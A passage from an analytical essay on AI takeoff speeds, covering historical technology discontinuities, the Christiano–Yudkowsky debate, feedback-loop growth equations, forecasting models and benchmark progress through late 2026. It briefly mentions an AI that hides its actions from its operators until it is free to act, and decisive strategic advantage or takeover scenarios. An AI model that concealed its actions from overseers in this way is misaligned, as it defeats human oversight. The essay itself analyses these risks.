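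Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Grace found 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when it jumped by 140 years' worth of progress. It then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. If the pattern holds, people who have just seen a jump in AI should expect fast progress to continue.

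Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and part of it follows from arithmetic alone. When progress becomes fourteen times as fast, as it did with superconductors, one year brings as much progress as fourteen years did before. A researcher who takes one reading a year will therefore record a 13-year discontinuity even if progress never jumped. The faster pace also may not last. Egyptian builders went from the 62.5 metres of Djoser's pyramid to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

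### Christiano's slightly worse AI

The historical rates don't explain why progress should usually be smooth, but Christiano offered a reason in his 2018 essay. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse one first. He therefore expected a slightly worse AI to come before an incredibly intelligent one and transform the world, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military power as the more intelligent one would have.

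The profit motive strengthens the argument. Christiano reasons that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been profitable for someone to raise half as much to train a less capable AI that could still transform the world. A sharp jump would require every investor to pass up that opportunity.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in a long written exchange. Yudkowsky did not deny that there would be precursors, but he argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have anything like 95% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power. No currency launched a year before Bitcoin had most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason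 to do nothing suspicious, whereas one that can hide everything is free to act. Regulation can also limit a useful AI's effect. For example, a vaccine designed in an hour instead of a day reaches patients no sooner if approval takes months.

These examples show that Christiano's conclusion does not follow from the existence of a slightly worse AI. They are weaker evidence about what usually happens, because Bitcoin is one product and Christiano's argument is about a whole industry in which many companies sell whatever they have built so far. Yudkowsky agreed that industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement, but thought this would make no difference to whether people survived.

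Christiano added that a well-funded team can more easily make sudden gains in a field where nobody has spent much, but he expected AI companies to have spent trillions of dollars on research by the time it mattered. Yudkowsky asked whether the prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that he would not have much confidence in it then, because some of its important assumptions would have failed. His case for continuity therefore rests partly on a forecast about investment, and it would not apply to a transition that came before that investment.

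### Humans and chimpanzees

The hardest case for a gradualist is the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky raised in 2008. Their ancestors separated only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution. If a modest change to an ape's brain could open such a gap, a modest change to an AI might do something similar.

Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, not for science, technology or culture, so there may have been easy ways to make them better at science that selection did not favour. When the selection pressures changed, these abilities improved very fast. AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so they should pick up the easy gains as they go. On this view, progress is steady in whatever people or evolution select for, and can be abrupt in everything else.

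Shah gave an analogy in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A physics student who has never studied abstract algebra takes it up for research on relativity and learns it much faster than a beginner would. A chart of the student's skill in algebra would show a sudden leap, but only because the student had been trying to learn physics until then.

Yudkowsky thinks the human case is informative whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so not very many can separate us from chimpanzees. He concludes that a fairly small change in design can open up a huge range of new abilities, and that AI researchers might come across such a change too. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* reaches the milder conclusion that, since evolution moves in small steps, a rapid rise in ability suggests at least one very steep stretch along the route. The essay adds that AI researchers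 do not select for intelligence directly either, but for scores on narrower tasks. A commenter replied that evolution may have begun selecting for general intelligence very late and then improved it steadily, in which case the stretch is steep only on an evolutionary timescale.

The fullest critique of Christiano's answer is *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020). Ngo thinks the answer depends on two claims: that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AIs. He gives the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second a 30% chance.

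He has doubts about the first because culture may not be much use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. The skill then survives for an average of 1/(1 − p) links in the chain from teacher to pupil, which is ten at 90% accuracy and twenty at 95%. This small improvement in copying doubles how long the skill lasts, so culture could become valuable quite suddenly, whatever evolution was selecting for. But as one commenter pointed out, skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so the number of skills a group can pass on might still grow gradually.

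On the second claim, Ngo observed that researchers overlook things. For example, AI researchers dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's systems, after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. If researchers miss a simple idea for years while computers improve, the idea may have a much larger effect when somebody tries it. Shah was unconvinced because he thought even clumsy researchers would make steady progress as long as they kept judging AIs by their usefulness.

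Another commenter calculated from Ngo's figures that Christiano's answer had about an 85% chance of failing, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that they were several levels deep in arguments about arguments, that he was less sure at each level that they were discussing the right thing, and that there were many other considerations. This is a sound reason for caution, and it applies equally to people who think Christiano has won the argument.

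Ngo later moved closer to Christiano. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees mainly to the lack of accumulated culture while chimpanzees were evolving, which meant there was little selection for applying intelligence to technology. Quintin Pope makes a related point in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (the sharp left turn is a hypothesised point at which an AI's abilities generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not). Other animals lose almost everything they have learned when they die, whereas humans pass on much of what they learn. If that explains the human leap, a similar leap in AI would need a similar store of learning that developers are now throwing away.

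*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against confidence in any such explanation. Humans have evolved in environments shaped by culture for some ten thousand generations, so a trait that is unusual in modern humans may be a result of the leap rather than its cause. Still, the difference between humans and chimpanzees is an example of a small biological change having a large effect, and it should raise the starting probability somewhat. But it is only one example, and nobody has established how it happened.

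### Whether AI belongs with other technologies

All these rates assume that AI is comparable to ships and superconductors, and so belongs in the same reference class. Yudkowsky objects that gradualists fill the class with competitive manufacturing industries and then find reasons to exclude humans, fission and every other case that doesn't fit their view. If AGI is a new kind of thing, the history of technologies like bridges is very weak evidence about it.

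Ngo gives more specific reasons for doubt. Engineers design most machines in detail, but a training process mostly designs an AI, and its developers do not fully understand the result, so they may miss important ideas or train for something other than the ability they want. He prefers comparisons with fields that rely on a resource that is rapidly getting cheaper, such as DNA sequencing in genetics. Commenting on Sempere's post, the essayist Gwern asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous for the Aztecs, and doubted that finding continuity in old records was any use at all.

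AI Impacts replies that, whether or not AI is an ordinary product, people will spend a great deal on a very valuable improvement, and the spending offsets much of the sudden gain. If guns became a hundred times as useful once their bullets went just over 500 metres a second, gunmakers stuck at 100 metres a second would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach 500. Bullet speed might then jump, but buyers would get little more for their money than before. Measures that people care about and work hard to improve should therefore change more steadily than technical ones.

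Nuclear weapons fit this reasonably well. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, early bombs cost about as much per unit of explosive power as conventional explosives, and they became much cheaper than firebombing for the same destruction only by about 1950. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* adds that people who care about a measure search hard for ways to improve it, and that there are usually many small improvements to find. But its account of the bomb shows the limits of this reasoning. Until a few years before 1945, even physicists mostly thought such weapons were impossible, so nobody was making small investments in them.

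The wider data fit the same pattern. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six trends that came closer to measuring what the product was for averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps was large. Six trends is a very small sample, and Grace lists the effect of effort on smoothness among the questions the project left open.

Even if the reply is right, it covers only abilities that developers are trying to improve. They are not trying to make models better at deceiving them, for example. By Christiano's own reasoning, abilities that developers are not selecting for can change very quickly, and some of the most dangerous abilities may be among them.

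For the general usefulness of AI, which companies are working very hard to improve, a starting probability of a few per cent per decade seems reasonable for a century-sized jump. The probability of a jump of several years in at least one ability that matters should be a good deal higher, since there are many such abilities and the jump is much smaller. The starting probability still matters a lot after new evidence arrives. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a jump is coming as if it is not should raise a probability of 1% to about 9%, and a probability of 14% to about 62%.

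## Modelling takeoff: when smooth equations produce a sudden change

Unlike ships and superconductors, a good enough AI can design its successor, so the history of other technologies is an incomplete guide to AI. Each improvement in AI software adds to the research effort behind the next one, but further improvements get harder to find as the easy ideas run out. Economists who study growth model these two opposing effects with a smooth equation. Depending on the value of a single parameter, the equation produces either a gradual slowdown or a rise so steep that people living through it might mistake it for a jump.

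### The feedback loop, step by step

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work developers get out of a fixed amount of computing power, or compute. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Let I stand for research input, such as the number of researchers at work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

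growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate achieved by a team of fixed size halves when A doubles. The exponent λ measures how much the growth rate rises with research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4, because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.

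While humans do the research, research input I grows as fast as companies hire. Software efficiency A can then grow at a steady rate only if the extra researchers exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as I. This ratio is r, the returns to research, so in the long run each doubling of research input produces r doublings of software efficiency.

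Now suppose that AI takes over the research completely and the stock of compute stays fixed at c. Research input becomes I = cA, and substituting this into the law gives

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as A rises. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes only 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. If r is below 1, 2^(β − λ) is larger than 1 and each doubling takes longer than the one before. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work by the research organisation Epoch AI, calls the first outcome "foom" and the second "fizzle".

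In the table, λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the previous one at r = 1.5, and 1.15 times as long at r = 0.83.

| Doubling | Its length at r = 1.5 | Time since the start | Its length at r = 0.83 | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5th | 4.8 months | 40 months | 21 months | 6.8 years |
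| 10th | 1.5 months | 52 months | 43 months | 21 years |
| 20th | 4.5 days | 57.6 months | 15 years | 106 years |

At r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.794 times as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 12/(1 − 0.794), or about 58 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

The curve is continuous at every moment before month 58, but its slope eventually exceeds any fixed limit, so it fails the stricter Lipschitz condition for every K. A regulator who needs three months to respond can keep up with the first six doublings. The seventh takes exactly three months, and each later one ends before the regulator can respond.

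The equation partly supports Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode, since steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1. But growth can stay gradual for a long time even if r is not exactly 1. At r = 1.05, the eleventh doubling still takes more than eight months, and growth doesn't become infinite until about year 31.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how sharply it does so also depends on λ. Erdil and colleagues estimate a λ of about 0.39 for chess software. With that value and r = 1.5, each doubling is only 9% shorter than the last, and the 58 months become more than eleven years.

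No real software can become infinitely efficient, so some assumption must fail by the date when A becomes infinite. Presumably any task needs some minimum amount of computation, so the real curve must level off at some point. The important question is how far it climbs first. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the ceiling 6 to 16 powers of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. In their model, r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

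This makes a large difference. With their median r of 1.2 and a ceiling ten powers of ten away (about 33 doublings), r drops below 1 after five or six doublings, when efficiency has risen less than fiftyfold. Software still improves enormously after that, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software, including linear programming solvers, which find the best plan under a set of constraints, and SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

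| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges in the last four rows cover the middle 90% of the probability. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but the exception, chess, is based on much better data. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, the researchers had 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. For each of the other fields, they had one average rate of progress over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers. Epoch AI therefore gives the chess estimate the most weight.

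Even with good data, the estimate of r depends heavily on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the value that Erdil and colleagues got by fitting the whole equation. The division works only if both quantities have reached steady growth.

The chess estimate also measures returns to tests rather than to thinking. A company that replaced its staff with a million AI researchers without buying more chips would have far more ideas but no more capacity to test them. An r based on counting tests may not apply to that company.

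Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The smooth equation could not produce this, so Erdil and colleagues widened its random term to allow sudden gains. Even then, a jump that large was rare in their simulations. They also made sure to fit the model to data that included 2020, because without it the fitted random term had almost no jumps. Someone modelling chess software in 2019 would have had good statistical reasons to expect continuity, but would have been wrong within a year.

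Newer estimates have not settled whether the value is above or below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds a substantial probability that it is above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges extend below 1. The paper attributes this uncertainty to the data, because counts of papers miss ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, and counts of a company's own staff miss what it learns from academics. It recommends experiments to measure the returns directly.

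Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises a different problem. Most software progress may have come from better training data, and much of the measured gain from a handful of changes that pay off more the more compute a developer uses. If so, part of what looks like a return to research was a return to scale, which would stop growing if compute did. (The article also considers some earlier analyses overly conservative, so the corrections may not all lower r.)

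### Experiments, training runs and factories

Epoch AI warns that the basic equation assumes thinking alone drives progress. AI researchers also have to run experiments, which use compute, and in this scenario compute is fixed. Adding more researchers would improve the choice of experiments, but only up to a point.

How soon it reaches that point depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives three conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, thinking can replace experiments and the original condition, r above 1, still applies. If σ is exactly 1, r is multiplied by the share of research input that comes from thinking. With a share of one half, an r of 1.5 becomes an effective 0.75, and progress slows down. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps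 research input however many AIs are thinking. An explosion then requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, but in that case a constant number of human researchers could also have set one off.

Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1 and call this an important assumption. Their estimate of r, 0.4 to 3.6, already includes a reduction for the compute bottleneck. Nobody knows the true σ, but if it is a little below 1, the loop might appear to sustain itself for several doublings before the shortage of experiments stopped it. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* compares this way of representing the bottleneck with another and concludes that nobody can yet measure the most important unknown in its own model, which has no historical analogue.

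Training takes time as well. The twentieth doubling in the table lasts 4.5 days, which is too short to help a developer whose next model needs three months of training. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to train faster, though. If training becomes four times as efficient, they can train a model like the last one in a quarter of the time instead of training a better one. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their takeoff model in which developers do this, and their broad conclusions still held.

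Hardware and software have improved at similar rates in the past, and Epoch AI suggests that better hardware may have allowed researchers to try more demanding ideas. If so, software would improve more slowly on fixed hardware than it has in the past. But nobody expects compute to stay fixed. If c grows, research input grows faster than A, and progress can accelerate even with an r below 1. A software-only explosion is therefore the hardest kind to start, and evidence against it is much weaker evidence against an acceleration that also includes chip production.

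The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. That puts today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the strength at which a loop sustains itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but does not expect a fast takeoff.

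Naam also pointed to the absence of any runaway acceleration. That part of his case has been weaker since November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. But a company that hands its programming to AI gets a one-off gain at any value of r, so a doubled pace is not evidence that the loop can sustain itself. The pace would have to keep rising with each new generation of models to show that. Outsiders also cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

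A feedback loop that cannot sustain itself can still produce large changes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates that, once AI does all the research, the automated workforce would grow 100-fold even if efficiency kept improving only at its current pace. In the table, software also improves 100-fold in a little over ten years when r is 0.83.

### What forecasters have built on the loop

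Tom Davidson's 2023 "compute-centric" report modelled spending on compute and research into both hardware and software. It also modelled partial automation, in which AI does some of the work before it can do all of it. In such a model, the feedback loop starts weak and strengthens as AI does more, with no moment at which AI takes over research. This smoothness comes largely from the decision to model automation as gradual.

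Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model, published by the research organisation Forethought, starts later, when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. After that, the loop drives progress, and r determines whether the pace rises or falls.

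They ran the model many times with different parameter values and counted how many years of progress fitted into a short period. A year of progress means the amount made in a year at the recent rate, about half of which came from extra compute. The model holds compute fixed, so software improvements alone have to produce the full amount.

| Progress achieved | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
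|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. They trust the broad result that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now, and might be ten times as fast, but will not be thirty times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. To convey the scale, they suggest that six years' worth of progress might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human.

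Even ten years of progress in one year would fall just short of a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, because it would put AI only nine years ahead of its trend.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published more aggressive forecasts. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI researcher arrives eight months after an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this amounts to about six years of progress, and their own model gives roughly a 20% chance of a faster pace.

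The group later built a three-stage model in which AI first automates programming, then "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run), and finally improves itself in an intelligence explosion. The forecast depends heavily on how much effective compute (hardware combined with software efficiency) the first stage requires. The group originally set this requirement based on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation, or even whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

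The forecasts changed considerably in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. After METR estimated Anthropic's progress, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

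All the forecasters now think an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One of their methods kept only the runs of the old model that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is basically right. But the remaining runs came from the edge of the model's range, and the forecasters could not confidently explain why its prediction was wrong. A model whose prediction was badly wrong may have the wrong structure, and choosing among its runs cannot correct that.

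The simpler methods are a more reassuring check on the date because several do not depend on the feedback loop. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. These forecasts assume only that progress continues smoothly, so someone who trusts trends but doubts predictions of explosive progress could still conclude that there is very little time.

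None of these models can show a jump in ability. The basic equation fixes how fast A changes at each moment, so A cannot skip a value. Davidson and Houlden also assume that each doubling of effective compute will improve abilities by as much as it has in recent years, which rules out a sudden new skill at some threshold. In their main model, only the pace of progress changes abruptly, on the day the company deploys its AI researchers, and this change is built in as an assumption. In another version, they let the pace build up gradually. In the AI Futures Project's model, an automated programmer is a point on a rising curve of effective compute.

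Davidson and Houlden say that their model assumes smooth trends. It leaves out both a radically new kind of progress and the exhaustion of current methods, and they warn that it will understate the chance of extreme results in both directions. So these models are useful for working out how steep a continuous takeoff could be, but citing their smooth curves as evidence that takeoff will be continuous is circular.

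### How a six-month lead becomes a decisive one

Software efficiency is only indirectly related to what most people care about. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, instead measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Suppose that in 2028 an AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. Cotra describes three possibilities for how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

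In the fast scenario, AI spends months improving its own software until it is unfathomably superhuman, while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months or even days, the AI produces inventions that would have taken humans centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology. Someone who watched only factories and laboratories would see almost no change and then a sudden jump, although the software had been improving throughout.

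In the slow picture, AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but the loop has to include the physical work of making chips and everything else that AI depends on. People would see signs of this in the physical world before AI could do all of science. The world would still become unrecognisable within years.

In the third picture, there is no takeoff. Automated science makes research modestly faster or keeps it from stagnating. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could destroy humanity hold this view, and that many of them expect AGI soon but think it will transform the world slowly.

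A six-month lead in AI over a rival gives a country a very different lead in weapons in each of the three pictures. If technology advances at its old pace, the country is six months ahead in weapons. At ten times that pace it is five years ahead, and at 400 times it is two centuries ahead. Cotra thinks a centuries-long lead in weapons would probably give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to impose its will on everyone else.

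The feedback equation shows how such a gap could open without any jump. Suppose two companies follow the r = 1.5 path from the earlier table, with one always exactly six months behind the other. The leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts, 8.5 times as efficient after the leader's tenth doubling, and about 1,500 times as efficient after its twentieth. At r = 0.83, the same six-month lag produces a shrinking efficiency gap, which is only about 10% by the tenth doubling.

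Several things could keep the steep path from making anyone dominant. The follower might steal the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. The leader would also have to turn its advantage in software into one in weapons. Davidson and Houlden doubt that AI progress will speed up even thirtyfold, so a 400-fold speed-up in physical technology would need a very capable AI to accelerate engineering far more than it accelerates its own improvement. That is conceivable, since an AI far beyond human ability might work out in a week what would take engineers decades, but it would still have to build and test what it designed.

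When the leader reaches the ceiling on software, the follower is still six months behind, and six months later the two are level. The lead is decisive only if the leader uses those months to do something the follower cannot undo, such as disabling its rivals' weapons or seizing their data centres. The steepness of the curve helps determine whether a company or government could do that, but not whether the people in charge would choose to, or whether others would notice in time to stop them.

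## Checking the assumption against AI progress so far

The takeoff models assume continuity, so they cannot test it. AI's actual record can test it if people on each side say beforehand what they do not expect to see. How strongly a result favours one view depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two sides gave it. If a gradualist gave a result a 90% chance and someone who expects sharp jumps gave it 60%, the result multiplies the odds of gradualism over the other view by 1.5. Even an impressive result leaves the odds unchanged if both gave it 90%.

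### What each side ruled out in 2021

Christiano expects a measure to rise fairly steadily when many people work hard to improve it. If he is right, the general usefulness of AI should not jump by years' worth of progress from one model to the next, and an AI that can do research by itself should not appear while its predecessors are still no help to researchers.

Yudkowsky's view rules out less. He granted that earlier systems would foreshadow the final one, and he expected the economy to grow by about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. That forecast rules out a long boom, including the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano predicted, but it implies very little about test scores in the years beforehand. Early evidence therefore can't easily count for or against his view.

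In their late-2021 conversations, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one early event on which their forecasts differed. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those Olympiads.

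In 2024, Google DeepMind's system scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. It solved the hardest problem that year, which only five contestants managed, but it took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Each scored 35 points within the contest's time limits and failed only on the sixth problem, the hardest that year. Christiano had thought a gold very unlikely. He had thought it even less likely that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which had already happened in 2024 if one ignores the contest's time limits.

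The gold medals favour Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by a ratio of about 16 to 8, or two to one. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should move to 67% for Yudkowsky's, and someone who had given it 20% should move to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and someone who started at 50% should have moved only to 52% for his view.

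Even the two-to-one ratio probably overstates the evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because both men thought a gold medal unlikely. A forecaster who expected fast, smooth progress and gave it a 60% chance would have beaten Yudkowsky by almost four to one. The forecast mostly tested how soon people expected AI to be good at mathematics. The system that came one point short of gold in 2024 is the kind of slightly worse predecessor that Christiano's theory predicts.

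### Predicting broad ability

Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, used the scores of smaller language models to predict those of models trained with ten times as much compute. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, the predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score and 18 points for individual tasks.

Averages are easier to predict because many of the errors cancel. If the errors on BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks were independent and about 18 points each, the error in the average would be 18/√23, or a little under 4 points. The actual error is 6 points, which suggests that predictions sometimes miss in the same direction on many tasks at once, though not by much.

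Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about a hundred public models and found that three underlying factors explained roughly 97% of the differences in their benchmark scores. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that the researchers could predict from weaker models. They could also predict from simpler tests how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

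These results support the gradualist view of broad ability, but they are less reassuring about any particular ability. With an 18-point error, a dangerous skill could easily appear earlier than predicted. The results also come from a period when developers got most of their gains from larger training runs. Compute became a worse predictor of ability once reinforcement learning contributed more, as the large difference in ability between GPT-4o and o3 shows.

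Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) does not depend on compute. It combines many benchmarks by giving each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is large, a small gain in ability near that point raises the score a lot.

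Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November 2026 to estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

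An index like this is well suited to detecting a jump in general ability, which would raise a model's scores on most benchmarks together. A jump in one skill is harder to detect this way because the other benchmarks dilute it.

### The record score of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174 on the index, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain is about 4.3 months of progress at that rate.

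Some of that rise was expected from the trend, because time had passed since Astra's release. *The Month AI Conquered Math*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes OpenAI still describing Astra as its next major model on 1 August, so the two releases are at most 100 days apart. The trend would have added 3.8 points in 100 days. Fable 5.2 is therefore between 1.2 and 5 points above a trend line drawn through Astra's score, or about one to four months ahead of the trend.

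Bogaart and colleagues instead compare Fable 5.2 with the trend before Astra, and also find it above the trend. If Astra was ahead of that trend, measuring Fable 5.2 from the line through Astra understates its lead. But even if Astra was ten points ahead, Fable 5.2 would be only about a year early. To be a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, it would need to be ten years early, or 140 points above the trend.

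The excess may not exist. At dprkay's figure of 29 points a year for the recent trend, five points is about two months of progress, and Astra may well have come out two months before Fable 5.2. Bogaart and colleagues add that the score is "just one data point".

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record about a week later. Such a close result is to be expected in a crowded industry whose leading companies have similar resources and ideas. It counts a little against Yudkowsky's 2008 picture, in which one AI pulls far ahead of all others, although he could reply that the local jump is still to come.

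### How steady growth crosses many thresholds at once

Other measures moved much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

That score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so almost 30 points of the difference came from the adapted setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

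Under Epoch AI's formula, steady growth in ability could raise a score from 1% to 70% in eight months, even though the rise looks like a jump. If ability C rises in a straight line, so do the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. To go from 1% to 70.3% in eight months, the log-odds have to rise by 0.68 a month.

| Months after launch | Score if ability rises steadily |
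|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 6 | 38% |
| 8 | 70% |

Almost nothing seems to happen for the first two months. More than half of the total rise comes in the last four months, although ability grows no faster than it did earlier.

A curve through two points cannot prove that growth was steady, but it does predict scores for the models released in between. For the best models of September, it predicts a score near 38%. If they still scored about 1%, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

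Mathematics changed even more. djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

Steady growth can produce a burst like this if many problems are about equally hard. Suppose that the difficulties of 100 problems follow a bell curve centred on 180 index points, with a standard deviation of 5, and that a machine solves a problem once its ability exceeds the difficulty. At 14 points a year, ability rises by seven points every six months. The machine will have solved about 5 problems when it reaches 172, 42 when it reaches 179 and 88 when it reaches 186. If the standard deviation is 30 instead, it solves only about nine problems in each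 of those half-years. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the difficulty of open problems in index points.)

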